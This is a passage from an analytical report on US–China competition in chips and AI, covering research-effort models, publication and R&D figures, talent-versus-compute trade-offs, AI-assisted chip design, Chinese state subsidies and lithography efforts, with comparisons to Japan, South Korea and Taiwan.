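Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why λ is likely to be below 1. Two teams that design the same chip produce only one design, unlike two identical factories, which make twice as many goods as one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many people are available.

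In the example above, Country A has 1.25 times as much effort as Country B. If λ is 0.5, A's technology improves 1.25^0.5 ≈ 1.12 times as fast as B's, or about 12% faster. If λ is 0.75, it improves about 18% faster.

Nobody knows the right value of λ. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main results and test 0.75. They point out that weighting by pay already gives less weight to the weaker researchers a growing laboratory hires, so a low λ would partly count the same effect twice. They also expect λ to be lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one. By that reasoning, China would gain less from doubling its chip researchers in one year than from doubling them over ten.

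### What Moore's law has cost

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. To measure the research behind that growth, Bloom and colleagues add up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers from several countries, use patents to remove research on other products, and divide by the wage of skilled workers. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while chip density kept growing at 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to that growth therefore fell by a factor of 18.

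The increase ranges from 8-fold under the narrowest definition of the industry to 26-fold under the broadest. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

One objection is to measuring progress in percentages. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that a doubling today adds millions of times as many transistors as a doubling did in 1970, so it isn't surprising that it takes more researchers. Bloom and colleagues accept that measuring ideas in percentages is a convention, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Percentages are the right choice for comparing two countries because a lead in compute is a ratio. If China adds a fixed number of transistors while American chips double theirs, it does not narrow the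 American lead.

The same data give a rough value for β. Density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years.

18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14

Each doubling of density took about 14% more research effort than the one before, which makes β about 0.19 if λ is 1. SMIC is about one doubling behind TSMC, so on this estimate it has a small advantage and progresses about 14% faster than TSMC for the same effort.

The equation also shows how far ahead a lasting advantage in effort would put a country. If both countries raise their effort by 6.8% a year, a 25% advantage is worth 3.3 years:

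ln(1.25) ÷ 0.068 ≈ 3.3

Country A's technology would eventually be 3.3 years ahead of Country B's. Half of that gap would take about ten years to open, or about twenty if λ were 0.5. A burst of research spending lasting only a few years would therefore do little to change who leads.

This calculation unrealistically assumes that neither country learns from the other. TSMC spent about eight times as much on research as SMIC did in 2024, so the same formula would put SMIC about 31 years behind. SMIC is actually one doubling behind, or two years at the historical pace of Moore's law, because it bought machines that embody decades of foreign research and hired people who had already solved the problems elsewhere. Export controls and limits on hiring make both harder, so China's own research effort matters more now than it did ten years ago.

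### Who publishes chip research

The most widely used paper counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. According to ETO's *The state of global chip research*, researchers published about 475,000 papers on chip design and fabrication between 2018 and 2023. Chinese institutions contributed to 34% and American ones to 15%. Among the most-cited tenth of papers, 50% had Chinese authors and 22% had American ones.

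A newer ETO table, covering 2019 to 2024, gives very different figures. The citation-weighted rows below show each country's number of papers multiplied by its average citations per paper. The older country figures come from the Vivekananda International Foundation's *Global Trends on Chip Design and Fabrication-Related Research*, which reproduces ETO's earlier data.

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
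|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2018–2023 | 160,852 | 71,688 | 2.2 |
| Weighted by citations, 2018–2023 | 2.4 million | 1.3 million | 1.9 |
| Share of most-cited papers, 2018–2023 | 50% | 22% | 2.3 |
| Papers, 2019–2024 | 20,786 | 12,187 | 1.7 |
| Weighted by citations, 2019–2024 | 52,000 | 48,000 | 1.1 |
| Most-cited papers, 2019–2024 | 1,679 | 1,719 | 0.98 |

China's lead in highly cited work disappears in the newer data. Most of that change must come from something other than the research itself, because the periods overlap by five years and the newer total is less than 100,000 papers. ETO's *Documentation* suggests several possible causes. In October 2025, ETO changed its data sources and the software that matches authors to institutions. It has lost access to many Chinese journals, and its data for the latest two years may be incomplete. ETO also uses a language model to identify papers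 about chips from their titles and abstracts.

*International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026), from the US National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES), counts more than 100,000 semiconductor papers in 2024, 44% of them with Chinese authors. It defines the field differently from ETO, but it supports the older picture, and a Chinese lead of around two to one in published papers looks more credible than near-equality.

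Papers are still a weak guide to who can make better chips. Several of the most-cited papers in ETO's older count are about two-dimensional materials such as graphene, which are far from use in AI chips. TSMC and Nvidia are not among the ten companies that publish most in ETO's newer table, while State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, is among them with 98 papers. ASML has 66, despite its monopoly on EUV machines. ETO warns against using its figures to decide which country is ahead.

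### What the companies spend

Company research budgets are more closely tied to production than research papers are. The figures below come from annual reports for 2024, except Nvidia's, which covers the year to January 2025.

| Company | Research and development | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | $25.0 billion | Phones, networks, cars and chips |
| Nvidia | $12.9 billion | AI chips, networking and software |
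| TSMC | $6.4 billion | Manufacturing processes and packaging |
| ASML | $4.7 billion | Lithography machines |
| SMIC | $0.8 billion | Manufacturing processes |

Huawei has the largest budget but doesn't disclose how much of it goes to AI chips. According to Interface's *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), chip companies spend more than 16% of their revenue on research. As a rough estimate, 16% of the $12 billion in revenue that Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026 would fund about $1.9 billion of research a year. Nvidia's operating expenses, most of which are research, were $9.2 billion in one quarter of 2026.

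Huawei can spend more than its AI chip revenue would justify, because it has profits from other products and state support. It also has to do more kinds of research, because it works with Chinese suppliers on manufacturing processes and memory, which Nvidia leaves to others.

China's chip industry has been short of experienced people for years. An industry white paper for 2020–21 counted about 541,000 workers and projected that companies would need more than 760,000 by 2023. Such projections assume that every planned factory opens, so they tend to be too high. The shortage extends beyond China. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble finding engineers who know the most advanced design software.

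Recruits from abroad have helped China far more than a headcount would show. Liang Mong-song, a former senior research manager at TSMC and Samsung, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, and outside analysts found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in 2022. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Some recruits were offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000).

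These cases support giving experience a very high weight. They also show why China's supply of experienced foreigners may shrink. Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and fewer foreigners now have the latest knowledge and are free to sell it to China.

### Adding the allies

The American count should include researchers in allied countries for most of the supply chain, because American companies depend on TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers.

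The United States, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain, France and Taiwan together have about 204,000 papers, compared with China's 161,000, in the older counts that Vivekananda International Foundation reproduces. Including the allies turns China's lead of 2.2 to 1 over the United States alone into an allied lead of 1.3 to 1. Weighting by citations barely changes the allied lead, because high citation averages in the United States and Britain offset low ones in Japan and Taiwan.

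The allied total counts some papers more than once. A paper with authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. NCSES finds that 53% of American semiconductor papers in 2024 had a foreign co-author, compared with 17% of Chinese ones. If a fifth of the allied total were duplicates, the two sides would be about equal. Some papers also count for both the United States and China, since American and Chinese researchers wrote nearly 27,000 semiconductor papers together between 2002 and 2024.

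Allies matter even more in manufacturing, because without them the United States would have Intel's process research but not TSMC's or ASML's. Whether to count allies on the American side depends on the question. They belong there as long as their governments keep allowing sales to American companies and restricting sales to China, but the US government can't direct their budgets or assign their engineers.

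### Can better AI researchers make up for fewer chips?

Chip researchers increase the amount of compute a country can make, while AI researchers increase what a model can do with a given amount. A country with weak chip research but excellent AI research can therefore keep its models competitive without closing the compute gap. Anthropic lists talent, along with distillation and loopholes in export controls, as a reason that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones.

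In 2025 the AI Futures Project considered whether this advantage could decide the race. It wasn't sure that China would have better AI talent, because the United States recruits from the whole world, but it assumed for the sake of argument that China would eventually have a two- to fourfold advantage. It argued that even this would matter little, because new methods spread quickly between companies as staff change jobs and rivals study each other's models. It also argued that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra people would soon have to wait for chips.

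There is good evidence that methods spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories also produced reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed that they were possible. The spread of methods helps whichever country is behind. China gains if American methods leak to China faster than Chinese methods leak to the United States.

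The AI Futures Project estimated that a workforce a thousand times larger would produce a 25-fold speed-up, and argued that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers" by comparison. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain how the 25-fold figure was derived, and their intermediate estimates allow a more direct test of that argument. They estimate that 30 times as many researchers, with no extra compute, would make software progress about three times faster, and that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of their previous speed.

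If both effects follow a smooth curve, four times as many researchers would speed up progress about 1.6-fold, and having a fifth of the compute would slow it to 53% of its original rate.

1.6 × 0.53 ≈ 0.8

China would then make software progress at about 80% of the American rate. The extra researchers would make up for more than half of the slowdown caused by having less compute, but not all of it. China would need about seven times as many researchers to offset a fivefold compute disadvantage.

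The result is sensitive to the 40% figure, which is partly a guess. Six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 60%, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it to 40% because they thought work at the leading companies needed more compute. The table shows Chinese software progress as a share of American progress under both figures.

| China's position | 40% speed with a tenth of the compute | 60% speed with a tenth of the compute |
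|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers, a fifth of the compute | 66% | 87% |
| Four times the researchers, a fifth of the compute | 82% | 110% |
| Twice the researchers, a sixteenth of the compute | 41% | 68% |
| Four times the researchers, a sixteenth of the compute | 52% | 85% |

A fourfold talent advantage could put China slightly ahead in software at a compute ratio of about 5 to 1, which the AI Futures Project used in 2025. It could not do so in any of these cases at the 16 to 1 ratio that 80,000 Hours gives for 2026. The project's argument is therefore stronger today than when the project made it, mainly because its estimate of the compute gap was smaller. These figures also leave out the final training run, where extra researchers cannot substitute for chips.

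Company data don't settle how easily researchers can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely replace chips, but if it is 0, a company needs both in fixed proportions, and adding researchers without adding chips has no effect.

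Their first model gave 2.58, because companies used much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper. Their second model counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI model. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The second model gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI Futures Project's view is much closer to the second result.

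Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also counted total staff because they couldn't separate researchers from salespeople, and they didn't adjust for quality.

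The AI Futures Project adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. This ratio overstates the importance of compute in research, because most of the compute goes to training and serving finished models. If research compute is a third of training compute, it is at most a quarter of the total, or about 1.5 times the cost of labor. Companies evidently value both research compute and labor highly.

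### When AI does the chip research

AI systems that design chips would blur the line between compute and researchers. A country could then turn some of its chips into research effort:

E = Σ qᵢnᵢ + q × (compute used for research ÷ compute per AI researcher)

Here q is the weight of one AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected that a leading company with 10 million H100e could run about 200,000 automated AI researchers on 5% of them, or about 2.5 H100e each. If automated chip designers needed the same amount, a country with seven times as much compute could run seven times as many. China's larger population would then matter little, and a lead in compute would help the leading country stay ahead.

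Evidence from 2026 shows real gains, but none on that scale. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to finish the design of Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, and that AI is cutting the normal cycle from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Broadcom has designed many similar chips, so AI doesn't account for all of the speedup. In August the startup Architect Labs announced a chip designed almost entirely by AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, human engineers generally still choose the architecture and decide what a chip should do.

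The companies that sell chip design software are now building AI agents into it. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate the market, has seven specialised agents. ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi* adds that more than 50 customer projects are using the company's agent technology. Fujitsu, an early customer, reported a 10% to 30% productivity gain in writing the code that describes a chip's circuits.

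If every chip researcher in Country A became 10% to 30% more productive, research effort would rise by the same amount, and progress would speed up by 5% to 14% with λ at 0.5. Country A gains about as much from its 25% advantage in the earlier example. But Fujitsu's figure covers only one stage of design, so the gain for a whole project is probably smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the general point that, in AI research, if agents can do only part of the work, a shortage of people to do the rest will slow the research.

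Most claims of larger gains come from the companies selling the tools. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that the published speed-ups were all vendors' or customers' own figures, often measured against different baselines. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports an industry survey in which only 5% of respondents in 2026 had a chip that worked the first time it was manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. The scientist who leads the survey warned against blaming a single cause, and chips have become more complicated, but AI tools have clearly not yet made chip design routine.

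The United States is better placed to gain from these tools. It has more compute to run them on, and two of the three dominant chip-design software companies, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third, Siemens EDA, belongs to a German group. China has such tools too. The chairman of Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier, said in September that its agent had cut one layout task from four weeks to one, according to Tom's Hardware.

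Faster design would also help Huawei less than Nvidia for now, because a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output. AI could eventually help raise that output too, by finding the causes of defects and improving yields at CXMT and SMIC. But this work needs data from real production lines, and testing each change takes weeks of processing, so data and testing time would soon limit progress more than the number of AI researchers.

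## What state spending on chips has bought

China has spent more public money on chips since 2014 than any other country. The money helped build a large memory industry, many factories for older chips and a 7-nanometre process that works without EUV lithography. It has not given China the lead in any part of AI chip production. Experience in China and elsewhere suggests that state money achieves much more when an industry can also get foreign machines and know-how.

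### How much China has spent

The best-known total for China's state investment in chips, more than $150 billion, comes from an early 2026 New York Times article, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 summarised. Fortune (2017) reported that China planned to give its chip industry $150 billion in aid between 2015 and 2025, so the recent total may partly repeat an old target.

A separate count supports the rough size. CSIS put China's policy spending on chips at $142 billion from 2014 to 2023, according to Index.vn's *China’s semiconductor policy spending about 3.6 times that of the United States*. The first two rounds of the government's Big Fund raised about $52 billion, according to Tiffert (2023) in *Silicon Triangle*, so most of the support must have come through other channels. The CSIS total excludes the fund's third round, in 2024. Adding all $47.5 billion of that round gives about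 $190 billion, though the fund will take years to invest it.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* argues that $150 billion may be a gross underestimate, because private and government-linked companies have invested tens of billions more. But the economist Pinelopi Goldberg pointed out in a 2025 talk at Princeton University that Beijing announces policies that provinces then carry out, so researchers often count the same money twice.

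China's $142 billion of state support for chips over ten years would pay for five to seven new factories, with nothing left for design, materials or machines. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new factory at about $20 billion, and ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) says the newest can cost more than $30 billion. China's support averaged $14 billion a year, whereas Zhou (2022) notes in *Competing With China* that TSMC alone announced more than $40 billion of investment for 2022.

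The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies and expects to sell them later. It is now selling some of its early holdings, including part of its stake in the chip designer Anlogic, according to Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund’ Trims Chip Stakes as Early Investments Mature* (2026). PolicyCN's *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* interprets the sales as a sign that companies will have to survive without state support. That seems premature, because the fund's third round is as large as the first two combined. The Standard reports that the round's money came from the central government and state-owned banks and enterprises, and PolicyCN itself says the round concentrates on the parts of the supply chain where China depends most on foreign suppliers.

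### Successes in memory and older chips

China's clearest success is in memory. CXMT and YMTC, both founded in 2016, received large investments from the Big Fund. CXMT now ranks fourth in DRAM. YMTC competes with Samsung and Micron in flash memory, which stores files in phones and data centres. Ordinary memory chips are standard products, so a new company can win customers by charging less.

China also became a substantial producer of older logic chips. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), uses a survey of companies that order wafers from outside factories. Chinese factories made 10% of the wafers in the survey between 2004 and 2019, while American factories made 7% and Taiwanese factories 56%. Older chips add little to AI compute, but SMIC earned revenue and gained experience by making them.

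SMIC's 7-nanometre process is a more surprising result. A 2023 teardown showed that the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone was made with it, and a later Huawei processor came close to the density of a 5-nanometre chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. Chris Mack of the semiconductor company Fractilia says that three exposures on the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines SMIC uses cost about the same as one with EUV, and that EUV is cheaper when four or more are needed. Each exposure also has to line up with the ones before it. Designers can leave more space to allow for errors, but this makes the chip bigger, so fewer fit on a wafer.

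By 2020, SMIC had raised more than $10 billion from state-affiliated funds and a Shanghai stock listing, according to The Wire China (2020). In 2018, it received 1.1 billion yuan in direct subsidies, more than twice its profit and nearly 5% of its revenue. Zhu and Guo calculate in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* that these subsidies had fallen to 2.3% of revenue by 2025. SMIC now depends less on cash subsidies, but it still benefits from years of state investment in its factories.

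### Where China still falls short

China is much weaker in AI chips and high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* quotes a CSIS researcher who calls China's subsidy programme a "disruptive failure" at the leading edge.

Results also vary among makers of chipmaking machines. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese companies sell more etching and deposition equipment than the American company KLA, although this comparison shows little because KLA mainly sells inspection equipment. In lithography, China makes about five machines a year, while ASML makes 130.

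Some of the money went to projects that failed completely. The best known is Wuhan Hongxin, which was backed by a local government and hired a former head of research at TSMC. It planned to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced chip factories, but never raised most of the money and collapsed in 2020 without selling a chip.

Since July 2022, corruption investigations have also brought down several people connected with the Big Fund. According to PolicyCN, they include its former general manager Ding Wenwu and another senior executive, Lu Jun, both still awaiting trial. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much money the fund lost. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for RAND by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), lists corruption and short time horizons among the weaknesses of government investment funds more generally. Many funds also have to invest in particular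 places. The researchers think tighter supervision alone is unlikely to solve these problems, because they come from how the funds are set up.

### The attempt to build lithography machines

China has made more progress with DUV machines than with EUV. In July 2026, Reuters identified Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion DUV machines, the type that SMIC uses for its most advanced chips. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The machines need more testing and are still well behind ASML's. If they work, SMIC and CXMT could keep expanding even if the Netherlands stopped selling DUV machines to China.

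The EUV prototype in Shenzhen dates from early 2025 and fills nearly a whole factory floor. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* describes how engineers used parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. The hardest part to copy is the set of mirrors, which the German company Zeiss takes months to make and align for ASML. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

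The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to James. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography. The same month, the startup Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. The company says it needs three to five years to turn the light source into a commercial product.

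ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long the rest might take. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the sources in ASML's early machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012. TSMC began using EUV for commercial chips seven years later, in 2019. At the same pace, a Chinese machine based on Langdao's source would be ready for commercial production around 2033. China could move faster because it knows the method works and has hired people who used to build EUV machines. But Langdao seems to measure its power at the source, before the mirrors absorb much of the light, so it may be further behind than the comparison suggests.

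Outside experts are sceptical too. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China could build one working machine but is unlikely to have one suitable for mass production within the next decade. He notes in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never got EUV to work. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that China still had a very long way to go. According to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*, he also argued that Chinese chipmakers have little reason to develop alternatives while they can buy from ASML. That argument suits ASML, which wants to keep selling in China, but it is plausible, because a chipmaker that can buy a proven DUV machine takes a risk by choosing an untested one.

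### What subsidies do to companies

*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022), the broadest study of Chinese subsidies, finds no gain in productivity. It uses data on the subsidies that companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose since 2007, which rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. The researchers estimated each company's productivity as the part of its sales that its workers, assets and purchased materials could not explain. They checked which companies received subsidies and how productivity changed afterwards.

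Less productive companies tended to get more money, and their productivity then fell slightly further. Even subsidies for research or new equipment had no significant effect on productivity. Companies employed more people when they received subsidies, but SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?* adds that employment later declined, possibly because some companies had manipulated their numbers to qualify. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) compared companies targeted by the 2015 industrial plan with others and found that the targeted companies received more innovation subsidies but showed little sign of better productivity, more patents or higher profits.

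These results are weak evidence about chip factories. The main study covers every industry and counts only direct payments, so it leaves out the Big Fund's investments. It also follows each subsidy for only three years. A chipmaker has a new factory on its books long before it sells many chips from it, and will look unproductive in the meantime. The researchers call their analysis largely descriptive and don't claim to have proved that subsidies caused the decline.

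Investing through funds may work better than giving subsidies. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (2026) studies a budget reform that led local governments to replace some subsidies with venture capital. Afterwards, fewer companies entered the market, but the new ones were better and private investors put in more money. However, funding young companies is very different from paying for a chip factory.

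Subsidies do seem to increase sales. Cheng, Liang and colleagues compared Chinese companies' subsidies with customs records, and report in a VoxEU column that an increase of one standard deviation in a company's subsidies raised the value of its exports by about 10%. Subsidies to a company's suppliers also increased its exports. For a country that wants more compute, output matters more than profit, so a subsidy could succeed even if the company stayed inefficient.

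The OECD found that subsidies explained nearly 60% of Chinese companies' recent gains in overseas market share, according to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report*. BOFIT (2026) puts these companies' average subsidy in 2024 at 3.1% of revenue. The OECD's database covers grants, tax concessions and cheap finance for 525 large industrial companies. OECD (2026) ranks solar equipment, semiconductors and heavy industries as the most subsidised sectors from 2005 to 2024.

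Zhu and Guo dispute how the OECD measures cheap loans, which account for two thirds of its estimate for China. The OECD treats China's official lending benchmark as the lowest rate a healthy company could get. But banks made almost half of all loans in March 2026 below that rate, so many of the loans the OECD counts as subsidised may have been ordinary. This is a good objection to the loan figures. Their broader claim, that China's new industries don't depend on state support, is less convincing for chips. They treat equity as market finance, but nearly half of the equity investment in Chinese AI chip and server companies comes from government funds.

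### Learning by making chips

The study by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues deals directly with chip factories. It estimates how much their costs fall with experience, using 17,089 survey responses on wafer prices from 2004 to 2019. Leaving out wages, quality and other factors, the model is:

cost ∝ H^γ

H = 1 + own output + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other producers' output

H is a factory's experience with one technology, such as 90-nanometre chips. "Own output" is everything it has made with that technology so far, and the last term covers what factories in other countries have made with the same technology. The estimates are γ = −0.36, α = 0.18 and μ = 0.14. Each doubling of experience therefore cuts costs by about 22%:

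1 − 2^(−0.36) ≈ 0.22

The 95% confidence interval is 16% to 28%. If the researchers ignore what factories learn from foreign producers and from their own experience with other technologies, the estimate falls to 4.5%. Their evidence that factories learn from foreign producers comes mainly from prices. Chinese factories and other latecomers entered the market at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had charged, as though they had already learned from the leaders.

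A factory learns only a seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one it makes itself, but foreign producers together make so many that the effect is large. Suppose TSMC has made 100 million units with some process and SMIC has made 5 million. If SMIC can learn from TSMC's experience through shared suppliers, customers and engineers, it has the equivalent of 19 million units of experience instead of 5 million.

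5 + 0.14 × 100 = 19

(19 ÷ 5)^0.36 ≈ 1.6

Without foreign knowledge, SMIC's costs would be about 60% higher. The study estimates that subsidies lowered Chinese production costs by about 6% relative to Taiwan's. On these figures, subsidies of the usual size could not make up for complete isolation. But actual export controls block only part of the flow of foreign knowledge, since SMIC still buys ASML's DUV machines.

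The estimate of China's subsidies is rough. The researchers treat any cost advantage that their model can't explain as a subsidy, so unusually cheap land or electricity would count too. They found similar advantages in Japan (6.8%) and South Korea (6.6%), and a smaller one in the United States (4.3%), which suggests that China was not unusually generous per wafer. But the data end in 2019, leave out memory chips and don't cover research subsidies.

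### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States

The countries that spend the most on chips do not always lead the industry. CSIS puts state spending from 2014 to 2023 at $55 billion in South Korea, $47 billion in the European Union, $39 billion in the United States, $17.5 billion in Japan and $16 billion in Taiwan. Taiwan spent the least of the five but has the world's best logic factories. Its industry needed much more help at the beginning. The government built a pilot factory with technology from the American company RCA and later turned the project into private companies, including TSMC.

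Japan and South Korea also combined public money with foreign technology. In the 1950s and 1960s, Japan's industry ministry decided which companies could license foreign inventions and forced changes in Japan's favour in 40% of the agreements it reviewed. From 1976 to 1980, the government and five companies shared the cost of the VLSI project, which developed methods for making denser chips. Japanese companies led the world in memory by the mid-1980s, though South Korean companies later overtook them. The South Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s, while South Korean companies made at least 22 technology agreements with foreign partners in three years.

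Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies, and American companies were often willing to share what they knew with them. Even the American industry depended on the state at first, since the armed forces bought 72% of the integrated circuits it made in 1965.

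Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is a test of how much foreign help matters to a new chipmaker. Japan's chipmakers had stopped advancing at about 40 nanometres. By 2025 the government had promised Rapidus about 1.7 trillion yen (roughly $11 billion), IBM had taught its engineers a 2-nanometre process, and ASML had sold it an EUV machine. Rapidus made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in July 2025 and plans to begin mass production in 2027. SMIC has more than twenty years of experience and has had similar funding, but it can't buy an EUV machine or license IBM's process. Rapidus could still fail commercially, because making millions of good chips is much harder than making test transistors.

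The US CHIPS Act has mostly paid companies to build factories for technology they already had or were developing. TSMC, which was due to receive $6.6 billion in grants, began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the factory had produced its first Blackwell wafer. The factory makes American buyers less dependent on Taiwan, but its early output added little to their compute lead, because TSMC could already make the same chips in Taiwan.

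### Why solar panels and batteries were easier

State support made China dominant in solar panels and batteries within about two decades. Chips also received plenty of support, so the amount of money is unlikely to explain why China doesn't dominate them too. Three features of the chip industry probably matter more.

In the 2000s, Chinese solar companies bought production lines from Europe and the United States, learned to run them and then copied or improved the machines. No company has an ASML-like monopoly in solar equipment, and no group of governments stopped the sales while China was catching up.

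The best chips also improve much faster than the best solar panels. A panel with the efficiency of five years ago still sells if it is cheap enough. At the historical rate of 1.35-fold a year, AI chips do about 4.5 times as much work for the same area after five years, so matching them with an old design takes far more silicon, memory and electricity. China could win in solar by mass-producing a familiar product, but mass-producing 7-nanometre chips would leave its compute expensive.

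A chip factory's know-how is also harder to acquire, because engineers build it up on the production line, often together with ASML or their customers. Chinese negotiators had little to offer in exchange for this know-how until the 2010s, because foreign companies sold few chips for final use in China. Goldberg and colleagues cite the political scientist John Minnich, who contrasts chips with cars and wind turbines, where China could demand technology in return for market access.

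China's chip market is now much larger, and demand could begin to support chipmakers as subsidies did earlier. This happened in electric cars. Direct subsidies to the carmaker BYD fell from 58% of its profit in 2018 to about 7% in 2025 as sales grew, according to Zhu and Guo. SMIC can already sell nearly everything it makes, and higher prices give it more money to invest, but it still can't use that money to buy an EUV machine.

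### Waste, export controls or too little time

Waste alone is a poor explanation for China's shortfall. If corruption and bad projects were the main problem, China should have done badly in every kind of chip, but it did well in memory and older logic. Even if officials wasted a third of the $142 billion, the loss would be about $47 billion, only slightly more than TSMC planned to invest in 2022.

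Export controls explain more of China's lag, but China was behind before they took effect. The table shows when TSMC began volume production with each process and when SMIC's equivalent first appeared.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years |
| Close to 5 nanometres | 2020 | 2025 | At least 5 years |

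SMIC did not need EUV for its 14-nanometre process, so the ban on EUV sales can't explain its four-year lag behind TSMC in 2019. State money and experienced recruits then kept the gap from growing much, even as SMIC lost access to the best machines. The gap will probably widen now. If SMIC reaches the full density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process only in 2029, it will be nine years behind.

China may simply need more time, though its government has been trying to build a chip industry since the 1950s. A well-funded push in the 1990s yielded little, and another in the 2000s largely failed (Fortune, 2019). Those failures had causes that no longer apply. Many of the engineers who should have led the industry had spent their early years doing forced labor during the Cultural Revolution, and foreign partners left after the technology crash of 2001, according to Asterisk's *China's Silicon Future*.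 The program that began in 2014 had better engineers and much more money. An analyst quoted by DW thinks China may still need "a decade or so" to catch up.

The explanations also interact. China started late, and its spending gradually made up some of the lost ground in products for which China could buy machines. The controls then made further progress at the leading edge slower and more expensive, and waste added to the cost of the whole effort.

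RAND reached a similar judgement in 2025. It expected state support to speed up Chinese AI by providing talent, capital and subsidised compute, and to keep China at least a close second to the United States. But it doubted that even massive support could easily overcome the controls on AI chips and the machines that make them.

The best reply is that the bottleneck isn't fixed, because the controls have given China a reason to remove it. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign machines, so domestic toolmakers had few customers to learn from. Now SMIC and CXMT are waiting for Chinese DUV machines, and the Shenzhen prototype appeared in the same year that Fouquet said China would need "many, many years" to build one. The government also seems willing to keep paying. DiPippo and colleagues report that direct subsidies have declined since about 2022, but that the new five-year plan calls for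 "extraordinary measures" on integrated circuits. DW instead reads the plan as playing down earlier goals of chip dominance in favour of using AI more widely.

The reply is stronger for the 2030s than for the next few years. Replacing imported DUV machines with Chinese ones would not necessarily improve SMIC's transistor density, and a working EUV prototype in 2030 would still need years of adjustment before a factory could use it in production.

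## Who leads under different budgets and chip costs

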